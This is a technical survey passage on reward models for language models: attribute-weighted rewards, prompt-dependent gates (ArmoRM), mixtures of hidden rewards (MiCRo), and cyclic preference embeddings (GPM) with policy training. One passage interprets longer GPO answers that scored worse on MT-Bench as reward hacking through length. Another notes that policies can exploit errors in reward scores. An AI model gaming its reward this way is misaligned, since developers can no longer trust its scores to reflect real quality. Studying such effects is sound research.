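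Richer labels are another way to learn about several dimensions. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let labelers mark two options as incomparable, as well as prefer one or rate them equally good. Their model gives each option a vector of utilities. A large total difference makes a clear preference more likely, while a large spread between the dimensions makes "incomparable" more likely. Responses A and B differ by −0.4 on safety and +0.4 on detail, so the total is zero and the spread is large. With a conflict sensitivity of 5, a constant of 0.5 for indifference and 0 for incomparability, the model predicts "incomparable" 82% of the time. That label is reasonable if the labeler doesn't know whether the prompt is about maths or medication.

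The richer label has its own drawbacks. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more dimensions, no model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases has a loss that is convex in the utility differences. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training has this convexity, which makes fitting easier. The model also doesn't identify which dimension is which. It uses only the total and the spread, so swapping safety and detail changes none of its predictions. Someone still has to rate safety to find out which dimension represents it.

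### From diagnosis to form

| Finding | Form to try first |
|---|---|
| People contradict their own earlier labels about as often as they contradict each other | One flexible score, with more labels per pair |
| Each person is consistent, but people disagree even when the purpose is stated | A model of differences between people; prompt-dependent weights won't help |
| Disagreement shrinks when the purpose is stated | A score that takes the written context as input |
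| Attribute weights keep the same ratios in every class of prompt | Attributes with fixed weights |
| The ratios change, or verdicts flip more often under a new context than under a paraphrase | Attributes with prompt-dependent weights, or one flexible score if comparisons are plentiful |
| A response wins despite scoring lower on every attribute | The same form with a longer list of attributes |
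| The value of one attribute depends on the level of another | Product terms, or a gate if one attribute is a prerequisite |
| The same people reproduce a cycle on one prompt with its purpose stated | A pairwise score |

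## Fitting prompt-dependent weights over named attributes

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, an early reward model whose attribute weights depend on the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues first trained the model to predict ratings of 19 named attributes, such as honesty, verbosity and safety. They then froze those predictions and trained a small network, the gate, to set each attribute's weight based on the prompt. Because the attribute scores stay fixed while the gate trains, the model can't halve a score and double its weight to produce the same reward.

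### Scoring the attributes

Some preference datasets began as ratings. In UltraFeedback, for example, GPT-4 rated each response on several attributes, and the published comparisons come from those ratings. The conversion loses information, because a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. ArmoRM learns from the ratings directly. Let f(x, y) be the language model's internal state at the last token of the prompt and response. The score on attribute k is

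sₖ(x, y) = uₖ · f(x, y)

and training chooses the vector uₖ that minimizes the average of (sₖ(x, y) − rating)².

The features f come from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama-3 8B, which stays frozen. The first stage is therefore ordinary linear regression and runs on a CPU once the features are saved.

The ratings come from eight datasets with about 585,000 examples. Their scales differ (0 to 4 in HelpSteer, 1 to 10 in UltraFeedback, safe or unsafe in BeaverTails), so Wang and colleagues rescaled them all to run from 0 to 1. No dataset rates all 19 attributes, and each example trains only the attributes it has ratings for. The safety score, for instance, is trained only on 30,000 BeaverTails examples, so it extrapolates when the prompt is about coding. The code-readability score likewise extrapolates on a question about medication.

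### Taking out verbosity

Wang and colleagues found that most of the attributes were highly correlated with verbosity. A weighted sum with non-negative weights would inherit this bias, so they adjusted every attribute before combining them:

s′ₖ(x, y) = sₖ(x, y) − λₖ × s_verbosity(x, y)

They chose each λₖ so that the adjusted score has zero rank correlation with the verbosity score over the responses in UltraFeedback. With ordinary correlation, λₖ would be the slope of a regression of the original score on verbosity, so if helpfulness rose by 0.6 for each additional point of verbosity, λ for helpfulness would be 0.6.

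This removes the correlation on average, but not on every kind of prompt. An adjusted attribute could still favour long responses on technical prompts and short ones on trivia, provided the two effects cancel. If the gate then gives that attribute most of its weight on technical prompts, the bias towards length comes back.

The 19 attributes also don't include brevity. When someone asks for the capital of Australia in one word, the gate can't give brevity more weight, so it has to rely on another score, such as instruction-following, to account for the request.

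### Computing the weights and the reward

The gate takes the internal state at the last token of the prompt, f(x), and passes it through a network h with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. A softmax turns the 19 outputs into positive weights that sum to one:

wₖ(x) = e^(hₖ(f(x))) / Σⱼ e^(hⱼ(f(x)))

The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores:

R(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ(x) × s′ₖ(x, y)

The model computes f(x) anyway on its way to f(x, y), so the gate adds very little to the cost of scoring a response. To train it, Wang and colleagues used about a million comparisons from ten datasets and the loss

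loss = −log σ(β × [R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected)])

Only the gate and the scale β change during this stage. β serves the same purpose as the multiplier of 10 in the earlier maths and medication example. It starts at 100, so a gap of 0.02 gives a preference probability of 0.88.

In an invented example with three attributes besides verbosity, someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Response A is short, while Response B is longer and gets slightly better ratings.

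| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Score of B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| λ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| Adjusted score of A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | |
| Adjusted score of B | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.83 | |

Suppose the gate network outputs 0, 0.405 and 0.916 for the three attributes. Their exponentials are 1, 1.5 and 2.5, so the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Then

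R(A) = 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.675

R(B) = 0.2 × 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.83 = 0.667

With β = 100, the model predicts that 69% of labelers prefer A. Suppose two responses to a maths prompt had the same scores as A and B, and the gate gave weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The rewards would then be 0.535 for A and 0.547 for B, and the model would predict that 77% of labelers prefer B.

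In this example, the gate also changes the verbosity penalty as a side effect. The total penalty per point of verbosity is Σₖ wₖ(x) λₖ, which is 0.29 on the medication prompt and 0.39 on the maths prompt. It is higher on maths only because correctness has a larger λ than safety, and a developer looking at the three weights would not notice the difference.

### What explains the gain on RewardBench

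RewardBench is a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, and a model's score is the percentage of pairs it ranks correctly. Wang and colleagues used it to compare ArmoRM with the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its features and with a 340-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer2.

| Category | Bradley-Terry, 8B | ArmoRM, 8B | HelpSteer2 model, 340B |
|---|---|---|---|
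| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 | 87.1 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 | 91.5 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 | 93.7 |
| Prior sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 | 89.3 |

Nearly all the improvement over the Bradley-Terry model comes from Chat Hard and Reasoning, while the Chat score drops slightly. ArmoRM's near-tie with the 340B model depends on the prior sets; without them, ArmoRM averages 90.8 and the larger model averages 92.0.

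The 5.4-point gain can't be attributed to the gate alone because the two 8B models differ in other ways. ArmoRM also had the attribute ratings, the verbosity correction and a second round of training on a million comparisons, 80,000 of them from a dataset of step-by-step mathematical reasoning. That dataset might account for some of the rise in Reasoning.

A fixed-weight version would have separated these causes. Every attribute score is linear in f(x, y), so with fixed weights the model reduces to a single vector multiplied by f(x, y), the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. With a gate, the vector changes with the prompt, so *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, does not summarize ArmoRM's gate as one direction in feature space, because any single direction would be misleading. Wang and colleagues did not report the natural control, which is a single vector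 fitted to the same million comparisons on the same frozen features.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closest to this control in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They trained a later model, SMORM, on HelpSteer2's attribute ratings and ordinary comparisons. They report results for both a plain average of the attribute scores and a gate like ArmoRM's, using the same 7B base model and data.

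| Combination of attributes | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 94.4 | 61.8 | 83.6 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
| Trained gate | 95.0 | 80.5 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 89.0 |

The gain of 9.1 points is large, and Chat Hard again improves most, but a plain average is a weak baseline. HelpSteer2's five attributes include verbosity and complexity, and the average weights both as heavily as correctness on every prompt. Fitting fixed weights to the comparisons would surely have reduced the weights on both. The gain therefore combines the benefit of fitting the weights with the benefit of letting them vary by prompt. Zhang and colleagues did not test fitted fixed weights, which would have separated the two effects.

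### Training one score and the attributes together

SMORM deals with a practical difficulty in ArmoRM's first stage. Ratings on several attributes cost more to collect than simple comparisons, and a model trained on a small set of them tends to rank responses poorly. SMORM puts two linear layers on the same language model. One gives a single score r(x, y) and the other gives the attribute scores. Training minimizes the sum of their losses:

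−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) + Σₖ (sₖ(x, y) − rating)²

The first term averages over the comparisons and the second over the rated responses, which can come from different prompts. SMORM trains the language model, which ArmoRM freezes, so both kinds of data shape the features.

With 40,000 comparisons, joint training raised the plain average of the attributes from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench. On a 2B model, it also improved the single score from 64.2 to 71.0, without a gate or attribute weights. An ordinary scalar reward can therefore get some of the benefit of attribute ratings.

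Zhang and colleagues also optimized policies against these rewards, using prompts unlike the reward model's training data, and checked the results with a separate 7B reward model. The quality measured by that model rose steadily under SMORM. Using the single score alone worked about as well as averaging it with the attributes. They explain this with a theorem that gives a lower bound on the average attribute score m(x, y):

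m(x, y) ≥ c × r(x, y) − ε

where c and ε are constants. The theorem assumes that the two kinds of training signal agree on the whole. A higher single score then guarantees a higher floor under the attributes, but the attributes themselves can still be lower, and if ε is large the floor is too low to matter. The bound also applies to the plain average. A gate that puts most of its weight on safety could give a low reward to a response whose average is high.

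### Reading the weights

ArmoRM's weights can be a misleading guide to what matters on a prompt, for several reasons. One is that some of the 19 attributes are near-duplicates. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback each have a helpfulness rating, and HelpSteer's correctness is close to UltraFeedback's truthfulness. Wang and colleagues kept them separate because the raters differed (200 people in the United States for HelpSteer, GPT-4 for UltraFeedback). As noted earlier, comparisons only weakly determine how weight divides between attributes that rise and fall together, so it is safer to add up the weights of similar attributes before interpreting them.

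Taken literally, the correction formula requires λ = 1 for verbosity itself, which makes its adjusted score zero for every response. Any weight the gate gives verbosity therefore only shrinks the gaps between responses' overall scores. A weight of 0.3 on verbosity would indicate lower confidence about which response is better, and would not measure how much length matters.

An attribute's correct weight can be negative even when nobody dislikes that attribute. Suppose that raters' helpfulness scores equal real helpfulness plus half of politeness, and that people choose on real helpfulness alone. The best weights are then 1 for helpfulness and −0.5 for politeness. Forcing the second weight up to zero makes the weights look more sensible but leaves an unwanted bonus for politeness in the reward. *REMOR* (2025), which describes a system for writing peer reviews, fits Bradley-Terry weights to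 several aspects of a review. Some came out negative, which seemed implausible, so the final version requires positive weights. A softmax gate imposes the same restriction on every prompt, which is why ArmoRM has to subtract verbosity beforehand.

Even when the attributes are well separated, a gate might learn a prompt's topic rather than which attributes matter for it. Five of the ten datasets that trained ArmoRM's gate also supplied attribute ratings, and in some of them the comparisons derive from those ratings. For a prompt that resembles those in UltraFeedback, the gate could lower its loss by recognizing the dataset and putting most of the weight on UltraFeedback's overall score. It would then predict that dataset's held-out labels well without learning anything about users' priorities.

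One way to test whether the gate has learned more than topics is to write prompts that share a topic but call for different kinds of response. A pharmacy student revising side effects and a person who has just taken a double dose may use almost the same words. If the gate gives both prompts the same weights, it is probably responding to the medical topic and little else. This test is more demanding than shuffling prompts across a whole dataset, because even a gate that had learned only topics would do worse after the shuffle.

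### Hidden rewards instead of named attributes

Attribute ratings are expensive, and a fixed list may leave out something people care about. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, avoid both problems by learning several reward functions from comparisons alone. Their model assumes that each label comes from one of K hidden reward functions, with probabilities that depend on the prompt:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) × σ(rₖ(x, y₁) − rₖ(x, y₂))

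ArmoRM adds scores and then applies the logistic function, whereas MiCRo applies the logistic function first and then averages the probabilities. If two equally weighted rewards favour y₁ by 4 and y₂ by 1, averaging the scores gives a gap of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.63, because the first reward accounts for only half of the labels, however strongly it favours y₁. Unlike a weighted sum, a mixture can also reproduce the cycle in the earlier example with three rankings.

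Shen and colleagues prove that a single Bradley-Terry model always has some error when labels come from such a mixture, and that the error grows as the hidden rewards diverge. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the right rewards, because mixtures are hard or impossible to identify from ordinary comparisons. Here the rewards are all linear functions of the same frozen features, which narrows the possibilities, and a loss term pushes the weights towards equality so that no single reward dominates.

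The first stage produces K unnamed rewards and a router, which plays the same role as ArmoRM's gate. In the second stage, the router also takes a written context as input and trains on 50 examples for each evaluation criterion. For each example, the target weight of a reward is its old weight multiplied by e^(−loss/τ), rescaled so that the weights sum to one, where τ controls the size of the change. Suppose two rewards start with weights of 0.5 and assign the observed choice probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. With τ = 1, the new weights are 0.75 and 0.25, as Bayes' rule would give. The router then learns to output these targets.

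Unlike ArmoRM, MiCRo includes a control mixture whose weights are the same for every prompt. The table gives the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly on HelpSteer2 and on the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) data. The last column also shows results on RPR, but with rewards learned from preference-700K, a large general collection of comparisons.

| Model | HelpSteer2 | RPR | RPR, with rewards from preference-700K |
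|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 76.3 | 65.9 | 80.0 |
| Mixture with constant weights | 76.0 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| MiCRo | 78.3 | 82.2 | 81.0 |
| ArmoRM | 71.1 | 84.0 | – |

Letting the weights vary with the prompt adds 2.0 to 3.8 points over constant weights. The gain is uneven on RPR, where user-friendliness rises from 68.5 to 87.0 but scientific rigor falls from 90.5 to 81.2.

MiCRo's 16-point lead over a single reward on RPR reflects the training data more than the model. Shen and colleagues made a separate comparison from each criterion's rating, left out pairs on which all criteria agreed, and pooled the rest. The same two responses could therefore appear with opposite labels and nothing to explain the difference, and no single reward can fit such labels. When the rewards are trained on preference-700K, the lead is one point, which is probably closer to what a developer with ordinary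 comparisons should expect.

ArmoRM does slightly better than MiCRo on RPR and clearly worse on HelpSteer2. Because ArmoRM is also larger and uses far more detailed labels, this comparison can't show whether named or hidden rewards are better. Hidden rewards do have the disadvantage of lacking names to inspect. Shen and colleagues warn that one of them could encode a harmful preference, and finding it would require testing each reward separately.

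### Moving the context into the scores

Context can change how much a feature matters without changing a person's priorities. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, make this distinction for robots in a kitchen. Someone who values safety over speed wants the robot to keep away from a hot stove but doesn't care how close it gets to a cold one, even though their priorities are the same in both cases.

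Their method learns a calibrated version of each feature, which takes in the original feature and the state of the kitchen. The reward is then a weighted sum of calibrated features with constant weights. For example, let d be the distance from the stove and h its heat, both between 0 and 1, and define

d′ = 1 − h × (1 − d)

The calibrated feature d′ is 1 wherever the robot is when the stove is off, and equals d at full heat. At any given heat h, moving the robot changes d′ by h times the change in d. In this example, a constant weight of θ on d′ therefore ranks positions exactly as a context-dependent weight of θ × h on d would.

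The practical difference is that Forsey-Smerek and colleagues collect data by asking people about one feature at a time. A person sees two states, such as a full mug near a laptop and an empty mug in the same place. They say in which state the robot better respects the distance to the laptop, or that there is no difference. Because these questions compare different contexts, the answers can show that a feature no longer matters when the context changes. Ordinary preference labels for language models compare two responses to the same prompt, so they can't show this directly.

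In simulations, the method matched the baselines' accuracy with a tenth of the preference queries, and was up to 15% more accurate with only 5 to 10 queries. The simulated users suited the method well, since their preferences were weighted sums of calibrated features, as it assumes. In the most favourable experiment, the context-dependent feature was also specified to the method in advance. The advantage was smaller when all three features depended on context. The method also failed in the simulated case that motivates it, because the learned features did not fully capture that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off.

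Twelve people then taught the robot their own preferences. They rated the calibrated features as closer to what they wanted than the original ones, with little further improvement between 50 and 100 queries. Six wanted roughly the same thing when the robot carried a sharp utensil near a person, and the other six described five variations. A context dependence learned from one group may therefore fit another poorly.

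Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea in a reward model for language models in *From Constitutions to Control*. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, and kept the 89 that varied enough in their experiments or that they planned to adjust. Each criterion has the same weight for every prompt. The prompt affects the score through the scoring instructions, which state what to do when a criterion isn't relevant. For instance, a factual answer isn't penalized for lacking critical feedback when none was needed.

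To score sycophancy, the grader, a language model, also removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new response, and checks whether its judgment differs from the original's. Praise that appears in both responses isn't counted as sycophantic.

With this design, constant weights can handle many differences between prompts, because a criterion that doesn't apply has no effect on the ranking. But they can't express a change in priorities between two criteria that both apply, such as safety and detail in the maths and medication example.

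### Weights that people choose

A gate infers its weights from the prompt, but users can also set them. In Directional Preference Alignment, which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, the user gives a direction v whose squared components sum to one, and the reward is

R(x, v, y) = v₁ × helpfulness(x, y) + v₂ × verbosity(x, y)

Suppose one response scores 70 out of 100 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and another scores 60 and 40. A user who cares only about helpfulness chooses v = (1, 0) and gets the first response, by 70 to 60. A user who chooses v = (0.8, −0.6) gets the second, by 24 to 20.

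Helpfulness and verbosity are also correlated here, so rewarding helpfulness already makes responses longer. Training therefore never rewards verbosity and samples (helpfulness, verbosity) directions only between (1, 0) and (0.71, −0.71). For each prompt and direction, the policy generates 16 responses and is trained on the one with the highest reward, with the direction written into the policy's instructions. A single policy can then serve users with different directions.

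When scored by the reward model used in training, the resulting policy offered better combinations of helpfulness and brevity than direct preference optimization, but the two were roughly level when GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses. The first result mostly confirms that training raised the reward it targeted. A user who picks (0.8, −0.6) gets the same weights for a recipe and a legal question unless they change the direction.

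Developers can also start from fitted weights and correct them, as Gaebler and colleagues did. Three language models each scored responses on the 89 criteria and ranked the responses according to the constitution. A regression on each model's rankings then gave the initial weights. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. A reward for sycophancy would have been hard to spot in a single opaque score. Penalizing sycophancy instead made all three models' ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user claimed to like it, and this carried over to a type of text not used in training.

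Correcting one weight can change more than one behaviour. Raising the weight on helpfulness also made responses more harmful, which is expected on prompts selected because the more helpful response was less safe. More surprisingly, it shifted some models' answers to political questions towards liberal positions, most clearly in Gemma when the reward strongly favoured conservative arguments. The models in these experiments were trained only on the best response from a fixed pool. A policy that generates new responses during training has far more opportunities to exploit errors in the 89 scores.

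## Representing cyclic preferences with embeddings and prompt-dependent scales

Weighted sums of attributes can't represent cyclic preferences, and MiCRo's mixtures need several reward functions to do so. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (ICML 2025) presents the General Preference Model (GPM), which gives each response a vector and computes the preference between two responses from their vectors. Like ArmoRM, GPM has a gate that takes only the prompt as input.

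A network can also represent cycles if it takes both responses as input and predicts which one is preferred. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, call this the predominant method of preference learning in machine learning. Economists have long used similar functions to model non-transitive preferences. But ranking five responses this way takes 10 passes through a language model, or 20 if we run each pair in both orders because the prediction may depend on which response comes first. GPM takes five passes, and swapping two responses always reverses its prediction exactly.

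### From vectors to preferences

The language model processes the prompt and response, and an added layer turns its final hidden state into 2k numbers. These are the coordinates of k points, each in its own plane. In one plane, suppose response 1 has coordinates (a₁, b₁) and response 2 has (a₂, b₂). GPM turns the first vector a quarter-turn anticlockwise, which gives (−b₁, a₁), and takes its inner product with the second:

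a₁b₂ − b₁a₂

The matrix that rotates the embedding is called the model's skew-symmetric operator because swapping the two responses changes only the sign of the result. The result is the product of the two embeddings' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from response 1 to response 2, so response 1 is ahead when that angle is between zero and half a turn.

The gate outputs a scale λₗ(x) ≥ 0 for each plane, and the full score is the sum

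s(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = Σₗ λₗ(x) × (a₁ₗ b₂ₗ − b₁ₗ a₂ₗ)

The probability that people prefer response 1 is σ(s). Some formulas in the paper have the opposite sign, which only reverses the direction around the circle. GPM also rescales each vector of 2k numbers to length one.

A cycle needs only one plane. Suppose three responses point in directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866), C = (−0.5, −0.866)

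The scores are then

A against B: λ × [1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5)] = 0.866λ

B against C: λ × [(−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5)] = 0.866λ

C against A: λ × [(−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1] = 0.866λ

Each response beats the next with probability 0.70 if λ = 1, and 0.93 if λ = 3. With λ = 1, GPM thus reproduces the 70% cycle from the first section, for which the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts 50% on every pair. The cycle that came from pooling three equally common purposes, where each response wins two times in three, needs λ = 0.80. (During training, GPM divides the score by 0.1 before applying the logistic function, so scales a tenth as large give the same probabilities.)

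### What the gate can change

With one plane, the gate can only make preferences stronger or weaker, because λ(x) multiplies every score on the prompt by the same amount. With two planes, it can also reverse them. Suppose response A leads B by 0.3 in the first plane and trails by 0.3 in the second. Scales of 4 and 1 give a score of 0.9 and a 71% chance that people prefer A. Swapping the scales gives −0.9 and 29%.

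However, the layer that produces the vectors has access to the prompt, so it could produce the same reversal without a gate. The gate is more clearly useful for setting the size of the scores. If every scale is 1, two vectors of length one can't score more than 1 against each other, so without the division by 0.1, the probabilities would stay between 0.27 and 0.73.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* includes an appendix ablation that compares models with and without the gate on RewardBench, using two base models and four vector dimensions. With vectors of length one, the gate raised the average score in six of eight comparisons, and the mean change across all eight was a gain of 0.65 points. With unrestricted lengths, it raised the score in five of eight, and the mean change was close to zero.

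Removing the gate in this way may remove both of its effects at once. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated them in a model that adds a GPM score to an ordinary reward. It replaced the gate with a single learned constant, which can set the size of the GPM score but can't vary with the prompt. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer and harder benchmark, fell by 1.14, 0.36 and 0.40 points in three configurations and rose by 0.37 in the fourth. Varying the scale with the prompt probably helps a little, but the evidence is weak.

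The planes are also harder to interpret than ArmoRM's attributes. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* suggests that they may represent aspects such as helpfulness or style, but its experiments measure only how well the model ranks responses. The coordinates within a plane have no fixed meaning, because rotating all the vectors in it by the same angle leaves every score unchanged.

### Bradley-Terry as a special case

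If the vectors can have any length, one plane is enough to reproduce the Bradley-Terry model. Give each response the vector (r(x, y), 1) and set λ = 1. The score becomes

r(x, y₁) × 1 − 1 × r(x, y₂)

which is the difference in rewards. All the vectors end on a horizontal line, and a better response is simply further to the right.

With vectors of length one, this holds only approximately. In a single plane, each response is described by its angle θ, and the score is λ sin(θ₂ − θ₁). For small differences, the sine is close to the angle in radians, so the model behaves as if the reward were −λθ. With responses at 0°, 10° and 20°, neighbours score 0.174λ and the outer pair scores 0.342λ, close to the 0.347λ that Bradley-Terry would require. With responses at 0°, 60° and 120°, however, all three pairs score 0.866λ, so the first response's advantage over the third is no larger than its advantage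 over the second. The order is still transitive, as it is whenever all the vectors fit within half a turn.

A second plane removes the problem. Let each response have the vector

(r, c, √(1 − r² − c²), 0)

where c is a positive constant. The second plane takes up whatever length is left over and adds nothing to the score, because all its points lie on the same axis. The score is λ₁c(r₁ − r₂), exactly as Bradley-Terry requires, and any bounded set of rewards will fit if we first make them small enough.

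Each additional plane lets the model represent more complicated patterns. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that for an even number n of responses, n/2 planes can reproduce any set of pairwise scores if the vectors can have any length. Its experiments use models with one to four planes. The theorem guarantees that suitable vectors exist, but a network still has to learn to produce them for prompts and responses it hasn't seen.

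### Constructed cycles and ordinary comparisons

To test whether GPM can learn cycles, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* built four datasets from UltraFeedback's ratings for instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. It looked for sets of three responses in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, where the criterion could change from pair to pair, and labeled the winner of each pair by that pair's criterion. The datasets have 216 to 363 instances each. A GPM based on a 2B model ranked 100% of the test pairs correctly on all four. A Bradley-Terry model got 50.0% on one dataset and 61.6% to 62.9% on the others.

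The paper compares the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, but a scalar reward can get two of the three pairs in a cycle right by ranking A above B above C. Its ceiling is therefore 66.7%, and three of the four Bradley-Terry models came close to it. GPM's perfect score shows that training can find vectors for a cycle, but not that people have cyclic preferences. These cycles exist only because the criterion changes and isn't included in the model's input. If it were included, an ordinary reward model could fit every label.

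RewardBench has no preference cycles, so a scalar reward could in principle rank every pair correctly. GPM still did better than Bradley-Terry on it, especially with the smaller base model. Huang and colleagues later retrained both kinds of model from scratch.

| Base model | Results from | Bradley-Terry | GPM, one plane | GPM, two planes | GPM, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* | 74.85 | 80.33 | 80.43 | 82.29 (three planes) |
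| Gemma 2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.76 | 80.99 | 80.79 | 80.99 |
| Llama 8B | *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* | 90.56 | 91.37 | 91.60 | 91.90 (four planes) |
| Llama 8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.08 | 91.14 |

With one plane and the 2B model, GPM's lead shrinks from 5.5 points to 1.2, mostly because the retrained Bradley-Terry model is almost five points better. Huang and colleagues divided the scores by 0.1 for both kinds of model, but the original paper's Bradley-Terry loss has no such division, which may explain part of the change. The original headline figures, 82.29 and 91.90, are also slightly optimistic because they are the best of four vector sizes on the benchmark itself. Since the remaining lead of about a point can't come from representing cycles in the test data, the extra dimensions or the fixed vector length probably make the model easier to train.

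### Training a policy without a single reward

GPM has no r(x, y) for a policy to maximize, because a response's score depends on which response it is compared with. In each round of General Preference Optimization (GPO), introduced in the same paper, the policy generates several responses to a prompt, and GPM scores each one against all of them. The policy is then trained to raise each response's log-probability by ŝ/β, where ŝ is the response's average score and β controls how far the policy moves. The next round repeats this with responses from the updated policy.

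In the 120-degree cycle with λ = 1, suppose the policy gives A half of the time, and B and C a quarter each. C's average score is 0.5 × 0.866 − 0.25 × 0.866, or about 0.22, because it beats the most common response. A's average is zero and B's is −0.22. C therefore becomes more common, which later helps B, because B beats C. If all three are equally likely, every average is zero and the policy stops changing. The paper proves that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches such a balance, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. The theorem doesn't cover the final policy, which could still be moving around the cycle.

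GPO averages log-odds, whereas an earlier method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), averages win probabilities, so the two can change a response's probability in opposite directions. For example, a response that beats one opponent 99% of the time and each of three others 20% of the time has an average log-odds of +0.11, although it wins only 40% of its comparisons. GPO would make this response more likely, while SPPO would make it less likely.

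*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* trained an 8B Llama policy with both methods for three rounds. GPT-4 Turbo compared the policy's answers with reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The benchmark reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's bias towards longer answers. The table shows results from the final round, with lengths in tokens as given in the paper.

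| Training method and preference model | Raw win rate, Bradley-Terry → GPM | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 42.12 → 45.61 | 40.01 → 36.06 | 2,136 → 2,498 |
| GPO, 2B | 44.20 → 48.25 | 42.21 → 37.74 | 2,151 → 2,582 |
| SPPO, 8B | 40.92 → 41.64 | 42.55 → 39.45 | 1,948 → 2,385 |
| GPO, 8B | 38.56 → 41.54 | 40.37 → 38.98 | 1,969 → 3,249 |

Over all three rounds, GPM had the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons but the lower length-controlled rate in ten. Its final answers were 17% to 65% longer. The paper suggests that GPM may better recognise the value of comprehensive answers. But the policy with the longest answers scored only 7.54 out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation that GPT-4 grades, compared with 8.26 for the matching Bradley-Terry policy and 8.03 before any training. That looks more like reward hacking through length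 than better answers.

When Huang and colleagues trained policies with SPPO, GPM did slightly better than Bradley-Terry on the length-controlled win rate (40.25% against 40.08% with the 2B preference model, and 41.14% against 40.56% with the 8B one). Its answers were only 6% and 2% longer, respectively. GPM's worse result in the original paper may therefore depend on training details. On MT-Bench, however, both GPM policies again scored below Bradley-Terry and the untrained policy.

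### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Any set of pairwise scores splits in exactly one way into a ranking, or transitive, part and a cyclic part. Averaging each response's scores against all the responses, counting zero against itself, gives one number per response. The differences between these numbers form the ranking part, and what remains is the cyclic part. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) works through a family of examples that includes the following scores.

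| Pair | Score | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A over C | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The averages are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. The preferences are transitive even though the cyclic part isn't zero, because A beats B and both beat C. A cycle would appear only if the cyclic part were more than twice as large. Bradley-Terry still can't fit these scores, because it would need A to lead C by 4. So a non-zero cyclic part doesn't by itself show intransitivity, and GPM can fit a dataset better than Bradley-Terry even if no one's preferences form a cycle.

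The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) from Huang and colleagues learns the two parts separately. Its score is

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) + GPM score

The ordinary reward supplies the ranking, and the gate scales only the GPM part. The motivation is that GPM with a single plane can't represent one response beating three others that form a cycle among themselves. The three would all have to lie within half a turn anticlockwise of the best response, but responses confined to half a turn can't form a cycle. HRC can represent this pattern by giving the best response a reward of 2 and the others 0. With λ = 1, the GPM part can reduce that gap by at most 1, so the best response wins at least 73% of the time.

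Two planes also solve the problem without a separate reward. The first plane can represent the cycle, with the best response at its centre. In the second, the three other responses share a point, and the best response lies a quarter-turn clockwise from them. Huang and colleagues give this construction, which works for cycles of any length. They also claim that however many planes GPM has, there is some cycle for which it can't represent a response that beats every member. Their proof fixes the cycle's vectors in one arrangement and shows that no other vector beats them all, but this doesn't rule out other arrangements of the same cycle, including their own two-plane construction. The limit is therefore established only for one plane. With more planes, a suitable arrangement exists, but training may not find it.

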